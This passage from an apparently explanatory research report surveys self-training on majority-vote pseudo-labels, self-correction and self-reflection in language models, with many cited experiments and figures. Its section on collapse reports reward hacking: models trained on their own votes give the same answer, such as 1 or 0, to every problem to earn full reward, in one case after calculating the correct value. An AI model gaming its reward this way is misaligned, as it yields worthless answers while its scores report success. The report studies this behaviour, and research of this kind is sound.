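*p*′ = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

The number *k* is greater than 1 and is larger when developers let the model move further from its earlier behaviour. Real updates move the model in the same direction, but only part of the way.

The two imaginary models that illustrated voting each give the right answer with probability 0.4. With *k* = 2, three updates raise that probability to 0.84 in the model whose wrong answers are scattered, at 0.1 each. In the model that gives a single wrong answer with probability 0.5, three updates raise the probability of that wrong answer to 0.89 and reduce that of the right one to 0.09. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes, the model eventually gives it every time, whether or not it is correct.

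They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. The model's most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it became more confident in the answer it already had.

Training on many problems together is more complicated, because every problem affects the same weights. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems, nearly all with wrong majority answers, and it still improved on two mathematics competitions. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation. They calculated the change in weights that each solution would cause, and compared the total under majority votes with the total under correct answers. For five models, the two totals pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error.

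Errors from wrong majority votes mostly cancel out when they are unrelated. If 256 problems push the weights equally hard in the same direction, the combined push is 256 times as strong as one of them, but if the directions are unrelated, it is only about 16 times as strong, because random pushes add up as the square root of their number. Wilson and colleagues found that correct answers push the weights in a shared direction, while the errors from wrong votes were about as unrelated as random noise. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but the update as a whole still favoured the right answer on 82% of those problems. This transfer between problems may also be why the vote improved in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

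On this account, whether the errors have something in common matters more than how many labels are wrong. Randomly reversing up to 30% of correct scores preserved the direction of the update, but reversing the same share by a rule that penalised the longest correct solutions and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones destroyed it. Wilson and colleagues caution that their result concerns individual updates. Over a full run, training on correct answers still produced a more accurate majority vote.

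### Accuracy that rises and then collapses

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested what happens when the training continues. At every step, they had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the majority and 0 otherwise, and they then updated the model with reinforcement learning. The pseudo-labels came from the current model's answers at each step, so they changed along with the weights. Shafayat and colleagues call this Self-Rewarded Training, although the rewards come from counting answers, whereas in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* they come from a model's judgement.

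Researchers trained separate copies of a model on its own outputs for three sets of mathematics problems, and compared each with a copy trained on correct answers. They tested the copies on three sets of competition problems from outside the training data. At its best, self-training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with each training set. On two of the sets, it matched the peak accuracy from training on correct answers.

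On DAPO, the third and hardest set, with 17,398 problems, the self-trained model's accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy of the copy trained with correct answers. It then collapsed, while the other copy kept improving. By step 1,200, the self-trained model answered every problem with 1, next to a few meaningless words. For example, when asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, it produced the word "espionage" and a 1 instead of the correct answer, 8.

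The model's reward rose sharply as its accuracy fell. Giving the same answer to every problem guarantees a unanimous vote, so the model earns the maximum reward without doing any mathematics. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the developers did not intend. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on majority votes. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel. All its other samples also answered 0, so it received full reward.

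Rewards other than voting also lead to collapse. He and colleagues compared five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs, and accuracy rose and then fell with all five. Rewarding the probability of a whole solution led to very short answers, because each added token lowers that probability. Two rewards for low uncertainty led to repetitive text. Voting was among the slowest to fail, but it still collapsed after about 1,000 steps with the most stable settings the researchers found.

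The number of training problems made a large difference. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. It remained stable with 128 or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. This is surprising if the only danger is that the model becomes too confident on each problem separately. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains it with a simplified model of *N* problems, each with two possible answers:

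d*z*<sub>*i*</sub>/d*t* = (*η*/*N*) *F*(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>) + *ηλ*² ⟨*F*⟩

Here *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is how far the model leans towards one of the answers on problem *i*, and *F*(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the average push that voting adds to that lean. The average push over all problems is ⟨*F*⟩, *η* is the training step size, and *λ* is the strength of effects common to all answers, such as a general preference for the number 1.

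The first term strengthens the model's existing answer to each problem. It shrinks as *N* grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term pushes the model towards the same answer on every problem and does not shrink as *N* grows. It may be close to zero at the start, since the model favours different answers on different problems. But a small imbalance grows while the model is still undecided on most problems, and with more problems the imbalance has longer to grow before the model's answers to individual problems become fixed.

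Ding tested the idea on a small network of the type used for language models. Removing the shared influence prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But the theory's predictions for individual runs were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse.

A small training set does not guarantee safety either. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on problems from the AIME 2025 competition, which were too hard for it. Nearly all its majority answers were wrong from the start. Agreement among its samples rose to almost 100%, and its accuracy fell to zero.

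### Remedies for collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies on DAPO:

- **Stopping early.** They set aside 1% of the problems, with correct answers, and stopped when accuracy on these peaked. Accuracy on the other tests was then close to its best, because all of them peaked at about the same step.
- **Fixing the labels.** They took the majority answers from the original model and never updated them. Training remained stable and reached about the same accuracy, so updating the labels seems to have added risk for little benefit.
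- **Using easier problems.** They trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. Accuracy did not collapse during three passes through the data and came close to that of training on correct answers for the full set. Choosing the problems by how strongly the votes agreed also worked, and it required no correct answers. They acknowledge that longer training could still cause a collapse.

Other methods try to prevent wrong answers from winning the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to solutions that pass a check with an outside tool. *Co-rewarding* also has the model answer rephrased versions of each question, so an answer that depends on the exact wording is less likely to win. On three Qwen models, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels eventually fell sharply with plain voting but remained stable with rephrasing.

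Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether wrong labels cause the collapse. They used the correct answers to find the wrong pseudo-labels and left those out of training, and accuracy stabilised. This seems to conflict with Wilson and colleagues' finding that wrong votes do little harm. One possible explanation is that errors are mostly unrelated early in training and become more alike as the model drifts towards a common answer.

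Removing every wrong label requires a full answer key, so Wang and colleagues also developed a method that needs only some of the answers. Small classifiers predict which pseudo-labels are wrong and which of those would distort training most. People then supply correct answers for 20% of the problems, and the method leaves out the remaining doubtful ones. The results were better than with voting alone and much closer to those from training with all the correct answers.

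A model's own checks can also be reliable enough to train on when checking is easy. He et al. used the Countdown puzzle, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking a combination takes only arithmetic, which is easier than finding one. They had the model judge its own solutions and trained it on those judgements. The judgements became less accurate around step 200, as the model learned to exploit them, but then recovered, and accuracy on the puzzles kept rising. The base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts, while an instruction-tuned version succeeded with both. He et al. class this reward as "external" because it relies on a task that is easier to check than to solve. The judgements still come from the model that wrote the solutions, so they are not external feedback in the usual sense.

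A model's performance can collapse during self-training even when the scores are reliable. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on programming problems and rewarded it when its code passed an automatic grader. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Those figures come from a single run, but the same rise and fall appeared in repeated shorter runs. Lin attributes the collapse to the model settling on a narrow range of solutions that had earned rewards and losing its broader programming ability. Penalizing the model for moving too far from earlier weights did not prevent the collapse.

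Lin then compared remedies over ten consecutive rounds of 20 steps each. With the basic training method, the model finished at 11.8% on average. Stopping each round soon after the expected peak and continuing from the best version raised this to 22.2%. Switching to GRPO, which scores each solution relative to others for the same problem, gave 20.7%. Combining GRPO with early stopping gave only 17.0%, because one of the three runs collapsed in its last round.

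## Self-correction and self-refinement: revising an answer

Self-correction and self-refinement revise an answer that a model has already written, usually through the three stages of answer, feedback and revision. When one model does all the work, the stages are:

*r*<sub>0</sub> = *M*(*x*)

*f* = *M*(*x*, *r*<sub>0</sub>)

*r*<sub>1</sub> = *M*(*x*, *r*<sub>0</sub>, *f*)

Here *x* is the question, *M* is the model, *f* is the feedback, and *r*<sub>0</sub> and *r*<sub>1</sub> are again the first and revised answers. Each call also includes an instruction, such as a request to look for mistakes. Some methods leave out *f* and only prompt the model for a better answer, which Kamoi and colleagues call direct refinement.

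Self-Refine, a method from 2023, prompts a single model for an answer, then for feedback, then for a revision. It can repeat the last two steps several times.

"Refinement" is a broader term than "correction". A model can refine a blunt email into a polite one, or a slow program into a fast one, without removing an error. Rewriting the restaurant-bill solution that gave $96 is correction, because the right total is $108. Researchers can check a correction against an answer key, but for a refinement they need an evaluator to decide which version is better. They often use the two words interchangeably. Self-Refine's tests, for example, included mathematics problems, where the aim was to remove errors.

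### Five ways to classify a method

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed research published up to May 2024, which had conflicting results on whether models could correct themselves. They attributed much of the disagreement to the design of the experiments. The table applies their distinctions to the restaurant bill.

| Question about the method | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the feedback come from? | Intrinsic: the model rereads its solution and notices the missing appetizer | External: a calculator, a web page or a person reveals the mistake |
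| Which model revises? | Same-model: the one that wrote the solution | Cross-model: a different one reviews or rewrites it |
| When does the feedback arrive? | Post-hoc: after the complete solution | Generation-time: after a single step, such as adding up the food |
| How good was the first attempt? | Fair: as good as the available information and prompts allow | Unfair: weaker than necessary, for example because the prompt left out the tip |
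| Could the method work in ordinary use? | Realistic: yes | Unrealistic: no, because it uses an oracle label, here the known answer of $108 |

Generation-time correction resembles the corrections that a model may make unprompted within one chain of thought, but the feedback comes as a separate step.

Kamoi and colleagues consider self-correction fair if the first answer is the "best possible", meaning that the model wrote it with the same information that the revision step can use. RARR, a method for correcting factual claims, searches the web for evidence against an answer only after writing it. If the revised answer is more accurate, the improvement may come from the search, and the model might have done as well by searching at the start. But nobody can run a program to find its bugs before the model has written it, so Kamoi and colleagues count code execution as fair, although the feedback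 is external.

Which designs are acceptable depends on the research question. To test whether a model can correct its best work unaided, researchers need intrinsic feedback and a fair first answer. To test whether outside information helps with correction, they also need a fair first answer. To test only whether the final result beats other methods, they can use a weak first answer but need a strong baseline, such as voting. Kamoi and colleagues reject oracle labels for all three purposes.

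By these standards, they found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct their own answers in general tasks. Correction worked with reliable external feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning, and without either in a few tasks where checking an answer is unusually easy.

### The same method under different labels

Kamoi and colleagues list Self-Refine as intrinsic because the model writes its own feedback. They also list it as unfair because some of its prompts for the first answer had unclear instructions or worked examples with wrong labels, while its prompts for revision suited the task.

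Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, cite Self-Refine as an example of *extrinsic* self-correction, which they define as using feedback from people or stronger models. Self-Refine does not fit that definition well, since it needs neither. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, agree with Kamoi and colleagues that Self-Refine is intrinsic.

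A different definition of "intrinsic" may explain the disagreement. In *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) use the word for instructions that state only a goal, such as avoiding stereotypes, without details of what is wrong with the response. Self-Refine's feedback gives those details, so it is arguably not intrinsic by this definition, though it is if "intrinsic" means only that the model wrote the feedback itself.

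"Self-correction" can also cover much more than revising an answer. In their survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) treat repairs to either the output or the model as correction, so they include correction during training. Their examples include STaR and the fine-tuning of PaLM-540B on majority answers, both of which this report classes as self-training. They also include methods that rank several candidate answers and return the best. Kamoi and colleagues exclude these methods, along with voting.

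### Moral self-correction

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the term "moral self-correction" in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, where they tested whether models would avoid harmful outputs when told to. In one test question, a grandson and grandfather are trying to book a cab on a phone, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using it. The text does not contain the answer, so the right response is that it can't be determined, but a model that relies on a stereotype picks the grandfather.

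"The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models" compares three ways of asking questions that test for bias: plainly, with a request to avoid bias and stereotypes, and with that request plus a prompt to reason about how to follow it. In the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, the third version reduced measured bias by 84% compared with the plain question. The effect appeared in models with at least 22 billion parameters.

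In this experiment, Ganguli and colleagues asked the model to avoid bias before it had answered, so there was no *r*<sub>0</sub> to correct. Under the three-stage definition, they had written a better first prompt. Kamoi and colleagues recommend the same step to make tests of self-correction fair, saying that researchers who want harmless responses should ask for them at the start. Pan and colleagues classify the work as training-time correction because the models had already been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

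What counts as correct can also be unclear in this setting. Ganguli and colleagues asked models whether to admit a student to a law course, changing only the student's race. With the plain question, the largest model was 3% less likely to favour admitting Black students than white students. With the request and the reasoning, it was 7% more likely to do so. The researchers call this over-correction, but note that some people may want it as a response to historical injustice.

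Later experiments included several rounds of revision. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) added a moral instruction to the original question and then repeated an instruction after each response. On questions about social bias, a 7-billion-parameter model reached its best score in the first round and stayed there, so the whole gain came from adding the instruction to the question, before any revision. When the task was to write less toxic text, later rounds did help, and the results levelled off after about six. They attribute this levelling off to the repeated instructions, which activate moral concepts inside the model and make it less uncertain.

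A model can also write less harmful text without being good at recognising which text is less harmful. Liu, Qi and colleagues found that five rounds of intrinsic correction lowered the average toxicity score of Mistral-7B's text from 0.053 to 0.043, while feedback from a separate DeepSeek model lowered it to 0.022. When they showed Mistral-7B pairs of its own responses and asked which was less toxic, it chose correctly less often than its revisions had reduced toxicity. Their follow-up, *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), however, concludes that models can identify immoral aspects of their output but struggle to find the cause.

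### Oracle labels and weak first prompts

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, the 2023 paper that compared debate with voting, also introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction". Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated earlier experiments that had reported large gains, both with and without using the correct answers. They asked each model to answer, review its answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In the oracle version, which used the correct answers, a program checked each answer and stopped the process as soon as one was right.

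| Model and method | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| GPT-3.5, revised with oracle labels | 84.3% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, revised twice without them | 74.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4, revised with oracle labels | 97.5% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, revised twice without them | 89.0% | 80.0% |

With the oracle, the model revises only wrong answers, and it gets up to two more attempts at each. CommonSenseQA, a test of common sense, has five options per question, so a program that guessed at random among the four remaining options, without repeating itself, would find the right one within two attempts half the time. This would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 achieved. Most of the apparent correction on this test could therefore have come from using the oracle to decide when to stop.

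Without the oracle, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to fix a wrong one. In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, which are sold at four for $5. The model correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days. Asked to find problems with this answer, it reported a mistake that did not exist and changed the total. On another problem, the same request led it to correct the cost of some party gift bags from $18 to $24.

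Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues argue that such requests are biased, because asking a model to "find problems" implies that there are some. They also blame the experiment's random sampling, since a model that picks tokens at random may make a poor choice when evaluating its answer. They turned random sampling off and asked GPT-3.5 to verify whether its answer was the most appropriate. Accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.92% to 76.00%, or to 76.49% when they asked for the reasons before the verdict.

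These changes seem to prevent most of the damage, but they are weak evidence that the model can correct errors. If the test used the same 1,221 questions as Huang and colleagues, the larger gain is seven questions. The two objections also can't explain all of the earlier losses. Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo with random sampling off and told it that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect". Its accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems still fell, from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round and 90.0% after two.

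A weak first prompt can make a model appear to correct itself, even without an oracle. One of Self-Refine's tasks was to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not make clear that the passage had to include them all, but the feedback step asked the model to identify any that were missing. Self-Refine reported that revision raised the share of concepts included from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues ran the same prompts on a version of GPT-3.5, the share rose from 53.0% to 61.1%.

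They then added one sentence to the first prompt, asking for a paragraph that included all the concepts. The first attempt now scored 81.8%, well above either revised result, and revision lowered it to 75.1%. Most of the original benefit therefore probably came from telling the model, at the revision stage, what the task was. The decline is more surprising, because it is easy to check whether a word appears in a paragraph. Perhaps the model dropped some concepts while rewriting the text to fit in others.

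### Why didn't the model get it right the first time?

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer did not give the right one to begin with. This is puzzling only if the first answer is already the model's best, the model has nothing new to work with on a second attempt, and judging an answer takes the same ability as producing one.

Huang and colleagues defend the assumption about the first answer by arguing that a well-trained model, given a careful prompt, should already produce the optimal response for that prompt and method of choosing tokens. That response isn't necessarily the best the model could give, because a model writes one token at a time and cannot delete what it has written. If it starts the restaurant bill by taking 20% of $80, the rest of the solution has to follow from that or openly contradict it. With random sampling, the first answer is also only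 one of several the model might have given. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues make the related point that models sometimes give wrong answers despite having the relevant knowledge.

Even without external feedback, the model has more to work with on its second attempt, because it reads its first answer and its own comments along with the question and performs more computation before answering again. This can improve the answer. But Huang and colleagues point out that the extra text can also draw the model away from a good answer, as happened with the yogurts.

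Whether judging is easier than producing depends on the task. In a satisfiability problem, the model must make each of several variables true or false so that a whole formula comes out true. Here is a small example:

(*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or *c*) and (not *b* or not *c*)

Setting *a* and *c* to true and *b* to false satisfies all three clauses, as anyone can confirm by reading them. Finding a satisfying assignment is much harder when the formula is long. With 20 variables there are more than a million possible assignments, but checking any one still takes a single pass through the clauses. A model may therefore be able to recognise a solution that it could not reliably find.

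Some other tasks have this property because their answers have separate parts. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of naming politicians born in New York. Chain-of-Verification turns each name into a separate question about where that person was born, and answering these questions is easier than producing a correct list in one attempt. Arithmetic word problems are harder to check. To check a total of $96, the model more or less has to work out the bill again, and it may leave out the appetizer for the same reason as before.

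Even a model that recognises an error may be unable to repair it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the mistake and correcting it as abilities to measure separately. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which the models flagged 75.7% of incorrect responses across all checks, but the system corrected only 10.8% of the responses that were wrong at the start. Kamoi and colleagues identified feedback as the main bottleneck in earlier work, but in this system most of the flagged errors remained uncorrected.

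On tasks like satisfiability, a model can correct an answer it first got wrong because it can tell that its attempt fails and try again. When checking an answer amounts to solving the problem a second time, it is still mostly unclear why the model would succeed after failing the first time.

### Satisfiability problems and other tests in 2026

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested this idea on newer models. They chose tasks where a second look seemed likely to help, and turned random sampling off. The tasks were 234 satisfiability problems that all had solutions, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. For satisfiability, the model reviewed and revised its answer in one step. For BBEH and HLE, it wrote a separate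 critique first. The table shows accuracy before and after revision, in percent.

| Model | Satisfiability | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
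| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

The last row combines two models because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview during the study and Stav and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE.

Revision helped every model on satisfiability problems and removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. This is good evidence against the blanket claim that models cannot correct themselves. It is weaker evidence that revision is the best use of the extra computation, because Stav and colleagues did not compare it with a second independent attempt. Both prompts asked for an assignment that satisfied every clause, but only the revision prompt told the model to check the clauses one by one. Stav and colleagues took care not to add new information about the task at the revision stage, but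 a stricter test would put the checking instruction in the first prompt too.

The HLE gains are harder to interpret. Four of the five models began below 17%, while random guessing among five options would score 20%. A model that does worse than chance can improve by changing its answers, even without identifying which ones are wrong. Only two of the five gains were statistically significant.

Stav and colleagues also tried three word games, again with mixed results. In Wordle, where players guess a hidden word from feedback on earlier guesses, revision raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score from 0.088 to 0.275 out of 1 but did not help Mistral Large. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue 98.7% of the time when asked to reconsider, so it was not singling out its weaker clues for revision, and its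 average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

To see what the successful cases had in common, they had two other models rate BBEH's 23 sub-tasks by how easy the answers are to check and how much reasoning they require. Sub-tasks that rated higher on either measure tended to gain more, with rank correlations of 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning (1 would mean the orderings matched perfectly). Accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points on film recommendations, which rated low on both. But the largest gain, 16.2 points, was on logic puzzles rated harder to check than most other sub-tasks. That gain may have come from the additional reasoning and had little to do with verification.

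### Counting corrections and new errors

A change in accuracy combines two effects, which a simple equation separates:

new accuracy = old accuracy + wrong-to-right − right-to-wrong

Wrong-to-right is the share of all questions on which revision fixed a wrong answer, and right-to-wrong is the share on which it spoiled a right one. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, the figures are:

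35.00 + 12.75 − 13.25 = 34.50

Revision changed many answers but barely changed the accuracy. The model first got 140 of the 400 questions right. Revision fixed 51 wrong answers and spoiled 53 right ones, leaving 138 right. On satisfiability, the same model fixed 42 of the 234 answers and spoiled none. In the equation, an oracle sets the right-to-wrong term to zero.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, rewrites the equation to show how the result depends on the model's initial accuracy, *A*:

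change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × recovery rate − *A* × harm rate

The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. On BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a recovery rate of about 20% (51 of 260) and a harm rate of about 38% (53 of 140).

The more accurate a model is, the fewer wrong answers it has to fix and the more right answers it can lose. In Zhang's experiments, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B fixed 48.1% of its wrong answers on GSM8K and made only 4.2% of its right ones wrong. Its initial accuracy was about 80%, and revision raised it by 6.5 points. If it had started at 95% with the same two rates, revision would have lowered its accuracy by about 1.6 points.

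Revision leaves accuracy unchanged when the initial accuracy, *A*, equals the recovery rate divided by the sum of the recovery rate and the rate at which right answers are spoiled. The system in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* fixed 10.8% of initially wrong responses and spoiled 3.9% of initially right ones. At those rates, revision would lower accuracy if the initial accuracy were above about 73%. The rates are likely to change as models improve, however. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports that weaker models corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger one, and suggests that this is because the errors a strong model still makes are deeper and harder to fix.

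Zhang tested 29 models on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a correlation supports a causal claim. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Using 11 models on BoolQ, Zhang also compared five wordings of the request to revise, from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it least.

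The first answer needs as much scrutiny as the revision, as one of the largest gains shows. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K after revision corrected 381 wrong answers and made 44 correct ones wrong. But 17.4% is a very low score on grade-school problems. PaLM-540B scored about as low when it had to answer without written reasoning, and Llama's first prompt may have limited it in a similar way. If so, much of the gain is recovery from a weak start, and Kamoi and colleagues would call the comparison unfair.

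An unchanged score can also be misleading. OLMo-3-7B got the same 533 GSM8K problems right before and after revision. The software prompted the model to decide whether to keep or change each answer. It kept 869 answers based on the model's output and another 432 by default, so the unchanged score partly reflects the software's default rule.

Since revision corrects some answers and spoils others, a system could try to revise only when it is likely to help. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide when to revise, using information about the first answer, such as the model's confidence in it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but revising selectively left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory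 because the surviving records do not show in every case that the classifier was tested on different questions from those used to train it.

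## Self-reflection: reviews, stored lessons and reasoning steps

Self-reflection is text in which a model reviews its own earlier output, and researchers use the word for text written at different moments. In the restaurant bill example, the correct total is $108. If a user asks the model to review its $96 solution, the critique it writes is the feedback *f* in prompted revision. After a failed attempt, an agent may instead write a lesson for the next one, like the saved note about adding up every item before working out the tip. A model may also write "20% of $80 is $16. Wait, the appetizer counts too" in the middle of a chain of thought and carry on to $108. In that case nobody asked for a review, and the user may see only the correct answer.

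Evidence about one of these three kinds of self-reflection does not necessarily apply to the others. Models often change correct answers to wrong ones when asked to review their work, but a stored lesson could still help on a second attempt, and a model could still catch a mistake while reasoning.

### Reflexion and stored lessons

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, introduced a widely used method for storing lessons. It has three components. The Actor attempts the task, the Evaluator scores the attempt, and the Self-Reflection model writes the lesson. The Actor and the Self-Reflection model are language models with different prompts, while the Evaluator can also be a simple rule or a program. The method works as follows:

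1. The Actor attempts the task, and the software records its actions and what happened after each one.
2. The Evaluator scores the attempt, often only as a success or a failure.
3. After a failure, the Self-Reflection model reads the record, the score and any earlier lessons. It writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do next time.
4. The software adds this text to a memory, which usually holds between one and three lessons so that the input does not become too long.
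5. The software resets the task, and the Actor tries again with the lessons in its input.

For example, in one task from AlfWorld, a collection of household tasks that an agent carries out through text commands, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found a mug beside a desk lamp on desk 1 and picked up the mug, but then went to desk 2 to look for a lamp and tried to use one that was not there. After the failure, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, the agent went straight to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

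The lesson's explanation of the failure is doubtful. Both objects were on the same desk, so the order of the search hardly mattered, and the agent picked up the mug first on the second attempt too. The lamp's location was probably the part of the lesson that helped. That information is useful only in this room, which is enough for Reflexion because its agents retry the same task. The saved note about the restaurant bill is more general.

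Shinn and colleagues call their method "verbal reinforcement learning", since the score leads to written advice and not to a change in the weights.

With stored lessons, the agent completed 130 of 134 AlfWorld tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. A comparison agent that also retried after failures but stored no lessons stopped improving after six or seven rounds. On HotPotQA, the software compared each answer with the correct one, and the agent retried the questions it had got wrong. This check uses an oracle label, although the agent learned only that it had failed. Showing the model a record of its last attempt raised accuracy, and adding a written lesson raised it by a further eight points on a sample of 100 questions. The extra attempts cannot explain these gains, because plain retries with the same information fixed none of the failures.

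For programming tasks, the model wrote its own tests and the software ran them. GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, rose from 80.1% to 91.0%, but its score on a similar set called MBPP fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. Test quality probably explains the difference. The agent stops and submits its program once it passes all the model's own tests, and 1.4% of the programs that passed were wrong on HumanEval, compared with 16.3% on MBPP.

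Shinn and colleagues also removed the tests and the written lessons in turn, using 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| Model's own tests | Written lessons | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Shinn and colleagues explain the drop to 52% by saying that, without tests, the agent could not tell when a program was already correct and went on to make harmful edits. Neither reflection alone nor tests alone helped in this experiment.

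Reflexion also failed in some settings. In WebShop, where an agent searches an online shop for a requested product, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the lessons were unhelpful and results were not improving. A weaker model, StarChat-beta, solved 26% of HumanEval problems with or without Reflexion.

Developers still build agents this way. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes one that keeps only its three most recent lessons. Its Evaluator scores the agent after every action, so the agent can store a lesson partway through a task. This makes a stored lesson harder to distinguish from a recheck during reasoning.

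### DeepSeek-R1's "aha moment"

A much-discussed claim about reflection within a chain of thought comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pre-trained model, without worked examples of reasoning. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and a program rewarded those with the right answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. A second reward encouraged the required format, but neither rewarded the model for checking its work. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses became much longer.

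During training, the model began to interrupt its own reasoning. In the paper's example, it had to find the sum of the real solutions of this equation:

√(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*

DeepSeek's researchers present an example of a model going back over its work as evidence that it learned to rethink its approach. The model squared both sides of an equation twice and rearranged the result. It then wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and returned to the original equation. The printed algebra before the interruption is correct, and afterwards the model starts to repeat the same steps. The example stops before the final answer, and it doesn't show the model finding a mistake.

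The researchers also counted ten words they associated with reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "check" and "but". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. These counts are hard to interpret because "but" has many other uses, and because longer responses contain more words of every kind. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum response length, and the average length jumped. Part of the late rise in "wait" may be due to this change.

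*DeepSeek-R1* calls the training process "self-evolution". The rewards, however, came from outside the model, because they depended on known correct answers.

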